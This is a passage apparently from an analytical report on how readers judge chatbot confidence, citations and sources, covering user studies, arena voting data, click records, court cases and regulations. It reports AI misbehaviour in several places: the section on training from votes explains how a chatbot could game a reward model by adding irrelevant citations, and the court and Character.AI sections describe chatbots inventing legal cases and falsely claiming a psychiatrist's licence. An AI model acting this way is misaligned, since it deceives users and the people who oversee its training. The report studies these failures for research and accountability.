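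Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could learn from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they had no better one. The voter is in a stronger position because she can check GOV.UK.

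A chatbot can also express doubt by declining to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people thought definite answers sounded no more confident from a system that sometimes refused than from one that never did, even though a reader could reasonably place more confidence in the answers of a chatbot that abstains whenever it is unsure. People did perceive hallucinations as less confident than genuine answers, so the text gave them some clue.

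### Tone and strength of belief

A reader can also become more or less sure of something without changing her mind. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and moves to 80% after a chatbot supports it, makes the same decision as before but may be less inclined to check the claim. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured both belief switches, in which a person changes sides, and belief shifts, the number of points a person moves towards the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 100.

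In one study, 304 people judged factual claims and controversial opinions before and after reading an AI response that was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. People also changed sides more often after plain responses than after hedged ones, but emphatic responses did not reliably have this effect.

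Wu and colleagues compared the plain and emphatic tones each with the hedged tone, but not with each other, so it is less certain that the plain tone was more persuasive than the emphatic one. Participants thought the two had influenced them about equally. Responses with more facts, statistics and citations also changed more minds.

The language model wrote in the plain tone by default. A developer who doesn't change the tone may therefore get the most persuasive of the three, whether or not the answer is well supported.

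The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know it, so by making people move less towards its answers, hedges made them less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' study, where the AI was wrong half the time, hedges improved accuracy. Hedges need to be well calibrated because they help when the answer is wrong but do harm when it is right.

### How a calibrated figure can mislead

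Even if a chatbot is perfectly calibrated, a reader who checks only its doubtful answers can miss more than half of its errors. Suppose it gives 900 answers with 95% confidence and 100 with 60%. It gets 45 of the first group wrong and 40 of the second, so the reader misses 45 of the 85 errors.

Her strategy finds errors efficiently, but it doesn't account for how many confident answers there are. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) notes that people often struggle with probabilities and make mistakes such as the base-rate fallacy, which means neglecting how common something is.

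She may also draw the wrong lesson from one of the 45 confident errors. A calibrated system is wrong one time in 20 when it states 95% confidence. But one interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* said that a confident mistake would make him very mad and he would probably stop using AI. He also said that for a question about his own health, "high confidence" wouldn't do and the figure should be 100%, which a calibrated system can almost never give.

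Showing people how uncertain an answer is can also lead them to check it less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people saw uncertainty information for individual tokens, for the relations stated in an answer, or for the answer as a whole. When they saw it for relations, they clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often. They may have felt that somebody had already checked the answer, like the woman who thought that the chatbot had double-checked.

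All this assumes that the figures are calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to roughly 198% to 315%, instead of 100%, when the models treated the answers as their own.

### Whether a clearer explanation would help

*When Should I Trust This?* proposes that chatbots tell users what a confidence percentage means and how the system arrived at it, but it doesn't test either idea.

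One sentence explaining what the percentage means would probably clear up the confusion in the interviews. Readers are unlikely to mistake "Of every 100 answers we mark 85%, about 85 turn out to be right" for a promise that somebody has checked the particular answer they are reading. A developer with a good track record can support that statement with data.

Explaining where the uncertainty comes from seems less likely to have much effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports what appears to be the same 208-person fact-checking experiment as Warren and colleagues. Without an explanation, people's confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. With an explanation, the averages were 5.87 and 5.68.

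The explanation therefore made no visible difference to how people used the percentage. But everyone in that experiment could read the evidence, so the explanation may have added little. It also covered only why the system was unsure, so the result isn't evidence against the simpler fix of explaining what the percentage means.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. One interviewee suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer and asking readers to fact-check those. This is appealing because a single confidence figure for a list of ten documents doesn't show which one to look up. Given the result for tokens, it might work better to highlight a whole claim and put a source beside it.

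Explaining a confidence figure won't help a reader who understands it but doesn't act on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 23% of the answers without a hedge and 34% of those with one. People who had no AI answers searched for 93% of the questions, and spent less time on each than people who saw AI answers without hedges.

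## Records of what users prefer and do

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and they usually work on questions someone else chose. Live products record what people do when they ask their own questions, mainly as votes between two answers and clicks on links.

### How researchers analyse votes

Some sites let a user ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. Voters rarely explain their choice. To work out what they rewarded, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors by their head-to-head results, and add a term for each feature of interest:

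log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ × (x − y)

Here a and b are the overall strengths of the two models, and x and y are the amounts of some feature in their answers, such as the number of citations. Software finds the strengths and the coefficient γ that best fit all the votes. A positive γ means answers with more of the feature tended to win. If the strengths were left out of the fit, a good model that cited a lot would make citations look more popular than they are.

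Researchers usually rescale x − y so that one unit is a typical gap between two answers rather than one citation. If the models are equally strong and γ is 0.29, an answer one unit ahead wins about 57% of the time, since 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.29)) ≈ 0.57.

### General users and researchers

For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models, nearly all with web search, between March and May 2025. The site was open to anyone and drew 11,650 users from 136 countries. For about 800 conversations, a language model labelled each citation as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim it was cited for.

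*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did much the same for questions about scientific literature, but its voters were researchers. The first 102 had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers. A model labelled the citations for 3,000 of the site's 20,832 votes.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
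| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

General users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers penalised bad citations about as strongly as they rewarded good ones. The sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable, because a typical gap may be larger on one site than on the other, but the difference between a reward and a penalty is hard to dismiss.

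Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a chemist may recognise that a cited paper is about something else without opening it. SciArena's voters also had access to the cited papers, though they may not have read them. The result for general users fits Li and Aral's experiment, in which invented links raised trust as much as valid ones.

Some of the difference may come from how the two teams set up their analyses. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the contradictions may account for much of the negative coefficient. They also gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed the formatting, which left voters with fewer other differences to react to. In Search Arena, some of the "irrelevant" citations were still related to the topic, and voters may have found them useful. If the labelling model often confused supporting and irrelevant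 citations, as automated judges sometimes do, its mistakes would have made the two coefficients more similar.

Longer answers also did better on both sites. Because they have room for more citations of every kind, voters' apparent preference for irrelevant citations may partly be a preference for length. Voters cared less about length when they wanted a simple fact, as the voter in England does. For those questions, about 19% of Search Arena's prompts, the coefficient for length was only 0.156.

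General users also slightly favored answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events. This is a more plausible explanation than a preference for less authoritative sources.

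### More variety, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons. They controlled for each answer's length and for how much of its content the other answer lacked. They also separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured with the Shannon index:

variety = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of the answer's citations that go to each source. Three invented answers show the difference:

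| Answer | Citations | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2.0 |
| Cites four papers three times each | 12 | 2.0 |
| Cites twelve papers once each | 12 | 3.6 |

When an answer's lead in variety grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its lead in number of citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues' analysis had no separate term for variety, so their small positive coefficient for citation count doesn't necessarily contradict this result. When variety stays the same, extra citations are mostly repeats, as in the second answer. The third answer gains from its variety and loses from its count, so the results don't show that researchers want answers to draw on fewer papers.

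The effect of variety is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points. But Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in ResearchQA, a separate set of 169 comparisons by people with specialist training. Those voters also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

Length had no clear effect on the SciArena votes in this analysis, but unique content helped, so voters who seem to like long answers may partly like their content. In ResearchQA, though, length had the largest effect. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether citations supported the claims they were attached to, so their work can't settle the disagreement over irrelevant citations.

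They also asked four language models to choose between the same answers, without giving them the cited papers. On the SciArena comparisons, variety raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 5.2 to 7.5 points, roughly three to four times its effect on people. The effect of the number of citations differed between models. More citations lowered an answer's chance by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically to judge answers, and had no clear effect with two others.

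To test how much the references mattered, Hou and colleagues damaged the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles reduced the models' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the models that drop could have been chance. But wrong links would probably hinder a reader checking the answer much more than a wrong year would.

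### How often people open the links

Browsing records give some evidence of whether people check an answer, which votes don't. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied 900 American adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to Google results pages that had one.

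Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, reports that 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. About 520 of the 900 people made at least one search that produced a summary, and those people averaged about 24 such searches in the month. If they clicked a cited source in 1% of those searches, the average person would open one every three or four months.

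The true rate could be higher, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the summaries in April, when Google may have been citing different pages. Even if it were three times as high, people would leave the sources unopened on 97% of visits. Most AI users in the survey described earlier said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, which may be true if they meant very occasionally. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read AI search summaries, so many people could be skipping the sources (Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026)).

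Users of a specialised research tool opened sources more often, but still not often. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed more than 200,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One part of Asta writes reports with citations. Users opened a cited paper's page from 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality, and from 3.8% of those it rated as low quality.

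People probably opened papers because a good report made them want to read further. If they had been mainly checking doubtful claims, the worse reports should have attracted more clicks. Haddad and colleagues also treat these clicks as a sign of satisfaction.

Counting clicks on papers also leaves out some checking. Clicking a citation in an Asta report shows the relevant excerpt in the same window, much as Ray proposed, so a reader satisfied with the excerpt doesn't need to open the paper. Clicks to see these excerpts rose by 27% between users' first and fourth queries. People may learn to check as they get used to the tool, but those who stay for a fourth query may also be more diligent to begin with.

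AI summaries also seem to make people read other pages less. In the 2025 browsing data, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google tends to show summaries for longer searches and questions, so the two groups of searches differ. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the person and the form of the search, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it.

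Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, give much better causal evidence because they ran an experiment. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click by 34.5%. A university page about the experiment, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, adds that the summaries didn't make people more satisfied with their searches.

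People often leave Google without clicking for reasons unrelated to AI. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68% of all American Google searches in early 2026, with or without an AI summary, ended without a click to an outside site.

### What a model learns from votes

Votes can also shape the answers later users get. In a common form of training, developers use votes to build a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly on it. Anything that predicts votes can raise the score, including citations that appear to support a claim but don't.

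The coefficients give a rough idea of what a chatbot might learn. Suppose it can add a citation that has a probability s of supporting the claim and is otherwise irrelevant. For simplicity, treat one citation as one unit of the coefficients. On Search Arena's figures, the expected gain is

0.29s + 0.27(1 − s)

This is positive even when s is zero, so any citation is worth adding, and a supporting one earns only 0.02 more than an irrelevant one. On SciArena's figures, the expected gain is

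0.155s − 0.154(1 − s)

This is positive only when the citation is at least about as likely to be good as bad. A chatbot trained on the researchers' votes would therefore learn to leave out citations that are probably wrong, but one trained on the general users' votes would not.

A chatbot trained on the general users' votes could end up citing sources as often for its wrong answers as for its right ones. As the Bayes example showed, the presence of a citation would then be no evidence that an answer is right. Readers would have to open the source to learn more, and the browsing records suggest that they seldom do.

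These coefficients are only correlations. Nobody on either site varied the citations while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so we can't conclude from the votes that adding an irrelevant link to an answer would make people prefer it. For example, one of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests with a large search allowance and 57.6% with a medium one. The larger allowance brought in more sources to cite, but it may also have produced a better answer. Researchers could test this by adding or swapping citations at random and asking both general users and specialists to vote.

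The training problem doesn't depend on that experiment. Hou and colleagues point out that a model can learn to rely on a feature whether or not it causes people's preferences. If thorough searching produces both better answers and more citations, a reward model may learn to score answers higher for their citations. A chatbot could then increase its reward by adding citations without searching more thoroughly.

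How far this has happened in real products is unclear. None of the three teams trained a chatbot on the votes and measured how its citations changed. Products also differ too much for voters' tastes to be the only influence. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared three products on a set of 651 queries between June and September 2026. Gemini cited an average of 10.1 pages per answer and ChatGPT 2.0, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

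Developers can also change what they reward. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining votes with direct measures of factuality and citation support. Hou and colleagues recommend giving human voters clear criteria for judging citations and tools that show them the key passages. They also recommend giving language-model judges access to the cited documents, so the judges could detect links to the wrong paper.

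## Court cases and written requirements

Readers in the experiments lost nothing by believing a wrong answer, but the people in court cases have usually lost money or put somebody's legal claim at risk, and a judge has to decide who is responsible.

### The airline and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said customers could get the reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

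In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal records that the chatbot cited a source by linking the words "bereavement fares" to an Air Canada page. That page contradicted the chatbot's claim by stating that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel, so clicking the link would have exposed the mistake. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

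The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ruled in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, or why Moffatt should have known which part was accurate.

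Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Rivers decided that the reliance was reasonable despite the link. So a company may still be responsible for a false answer that links to a correct one.

The decision is of limited help to the voter in England because Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. A voter who asks a free, general chatbot about election law has bought nothing, and the chatbot's owner didn't make the rule. The case was also a small claim in which an employee represented Air Canada and the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked.

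Air Canada relied on contractual terms in its tariff, but Rivers rejected that defence because the airline never produced the relevant part of the tariff.

He awarded Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The decision gives enough figures for a reader to check the damages, and the amount is wrong. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which makes $1,640.36, but the decision gives the total as $1,630.36. The reduced fare to Toronto should be $380 + $62.12 + $22.11 = $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. Both errors reduced the damages, which should have been $670.88.

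### How an invented case gets into a brief

Lawyers cite earlier decisions because courts may have to follow them, so a made-up case is a serious matter. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023.

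Invented cases are easy to detect because legal citations are precise. "28 F.4th 742" means page 742 of volume 28 in a particular series of court reports, and anyone can look up what is there. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that looks up one citation at a time. A version for developers checks whole briefs against more than 18 million citations and flags any citation it can't find.

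Such citations still reach the courts. In its order in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds. Sethi had signed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented quotations to two real ones.

Several people could have caught this. The law graduate who drafted the brief worked under a firm policy that prohibited generative AI and required writers to check their citations. Sethi reviewed the draft, but he and Rounds didn't normally check the writers' citations, and no licensed lawyer read the cases. The government's lawyers replied to the brief without mentioning the problem. Both sides then asked the court to decide without a hearing. Rounds noticed the problem only because the court refused and he had to prepare for one.

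Each check was easy, but everyone could assume that somebody else had done it. A busy reader also has no particular reason to open a citation that looks normal, much as with the bare numerals in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

Sethi then told the court that the two names were typographical errors and replaced them with real cases that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. These didn't support the points he had cited them for, which is harder to catch than a citation to a case that doesn't exist. At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

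The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that they were also fined $2,500 each. The Ninth Circuit stressed that it wasn't punishing them for using AI. Lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a false brief, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The court added that an early admission and apology might have earned a lighter penalty.

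This resembles *Moffatt* in that responsibility seems to depend, as Blanchard and colleagues put it, on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether they disclosed that it could be wrong. It is also a practical answer to the earlier argument that nobody vouches for a language model's text, because whoever signs the text vouches for it.

### When the other side misses it too

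Judges have begun to blame lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's invented cases. According to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026), a lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* copied nonexistent cases from an earlier brief, and in March 2026 the appeals court also criticised opposing counsel for missing them. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports at least two cases in which judges refused legal fees or other relief to lawyers who hadn't caught the fakes.

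In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, as the law firm Steptoe recounts. Having opponents check each other works badly if both trust the same kind of tool.

An English case from October 2026 took longer to come to light. A senior prosecutor's written decision to continue prosecuting a child cited a nonexistent 2024 judgment, *R v J*, three times. She made the decision on 21 April, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed it six days later. The child's lawyers found the error only after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the document on 7 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The court's judgment doesn't mention AI, but the Guardian understood that *R v J* had appeared in an AI summary during an internet search.

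The High Court called the prosecutor's account of the error "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference. Rose (2026) explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges asked whether the legal principles attributed to *R v J* were wrong and decided they were not. The court indicated no action against the prosecutor.

The American lawyers' clients also won their case, yet the lawyers were suspended. The English judges were deciding whether the decision was legally sound, and a fake source doesn't make a true principle false. The American judges were deciding whether the lawyers had done their duty, which required them to cite real sources.

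### Counting the failures that somebody caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of these decisions don't involve a lawyer being punished. Vaquill analysed the American entries in October and found that 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction.

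The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. He may be right, but part of the latest drop is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarters are based on decision dates, at least 33 of those cases were decided before October, and the third-quarter figure may rise further.

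Charlotin also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. His database can't establish this, because it includes a case only if a court discusses the problem. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed, or how many briefs people wrote with AI and checked properly. Lee (2026) runs a similar count for Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which includes suspected cases. He told the Guardian that the true number may be far higher, since many lower courts never publish their decisions.

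Case reports can also mislead readers about which errors are common. Suppose courts notice 90% of invented cases but only 20% of real cases cited for points they don't support (both figures are hypothetical). If the reports contain 100 of each, there were about 111 invented cases and 500 miscited ones. The Ninth Circuit thought these subtler errors might prove more dangerous in the long run because lawyers and judges are less likely to spot them. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools built for lawyers.

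Finding the failures that nobody caught requires checking everything. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for science, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. By a conservative estimate, 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. Moderators of preprint sites and journals had stopped only a fraction of them. Court briefs differ too much from scientific papers for this to give an error rate for law, but it is a reason not to assume that few complaints mean few errors.

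### A chatbot with a medical licence

An AI system can also invent a credential for itself. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users create chatbot characters. The state alleges that one character told an investigator it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Like a legal citation, a licence number can be looked up in a minute, but a patient may not think to check it.

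Character.AI's defence is that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers. Disclaimers may not be enough, since a general warning had little effect on the medical students mentioned earlier. A specific claim to hold a licence is probably more persuasive than a standard notice on the same screen.

Pennsylvania is relying on its existing law against practising medicine without a licence. California has a law written for AI, Assembly Bill 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans wording in the advertising or functioning of AI systems that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. The state boards that license health professionals can enforce it, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

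AB 489 regulates who a chatbot appears to be and does not cover the accuracy of its answers. A chatbot breaks this law if it calls itself a doctor, even when it recommends the correct dose, but not if it admits to being software and recommends five times that dose. The law applies only to health care, so other rules would govern a chatbot that poses as a solicitor.

### What the rules require

Courts set the most direct requirement about sources. The UNC Law Library quotes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". But the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

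The US government's requirements for the language models it buys focus on confidence. An executive order of July 2025 set out two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models must be truthful and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order doesn't specify how uncertain a model must be before it has to acknowledge uncertainty, and it has no fixed scale of probabilities like the one in Directive 203.

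Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give the organisation using the system instructions that include its intended purpose and "the level of accuracy, including its metrics". This accuracy information covers the system as a whole and is close to the track record that a reliabilist wants. But the instructions go to the employer, not the applicant, and a general chatbot answering questions about voting would not normally count as high-risk.

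Article 50 covers more systems but requires less. People must be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That date did not change for the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities enforce both articles and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

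AI developers also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be "calibrated" and not to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its models should preferably express uncertainty in ordinary language, and give percentages if someone asks for them. Neither company requires a source for every factual claim.

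| Rule | Feature it mainly covers | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State court rule | Declared sources | Cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | Judges |
| AB 489 | Stated authority | No suggestion that a licensed professional is giving the advice | Health licensing boards |
| Unbiased AI Principles | Stated confidence | Acknowledgement of uncertainty | The agency buying the model |
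| Article 13 | Accuracy of the system | Accuracy figures and intended purpose | National authorities |
| Article 50 | Stated authority | Notice that the user is dealing with AI | National authorities |
| Constitution and Model Spec | Stated confidence | Uncertainty that matches what the model knows | The developer |

None of these rules would require a chatbot to tell the voter which country's election law it had assumed, although that is the easiest feature for her to check.

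Most of the requirements that anyone can test have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a chatbot tells users that it is an AI system. Deciding whether a case is accurately cited takes a careful reader. Testers can check an accuracy figure under Article 13 by repeating the measurement if they have access to the system and similar data.

"Acknowledge uncertainty" is harder to test, because a model could satisfy it by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. An agency would need two sets of questions, one on which reliable sources conflict and one on which they agree. A model that hedges on 95 of 100 questions in the first set and 90 of 100 in the second is barely distinguishing between them. One that hedges on 80 and 10 is following the principle as it was presumably intended, even though it hedges less often.

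OpenAI's ranking leaves a similar gap. It ranks abstaining above answering wrongly but doesn't say how confident the model should be before it answers, so a model that abstains below 50% confidence and one that abstains below 90% could both be consistent with it. Outsiders can measure calibration, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly overconfident in the test described earlier. No regulator penalises a developer simply for missing its own calibration target, so correcting overconfidence is up to the company.
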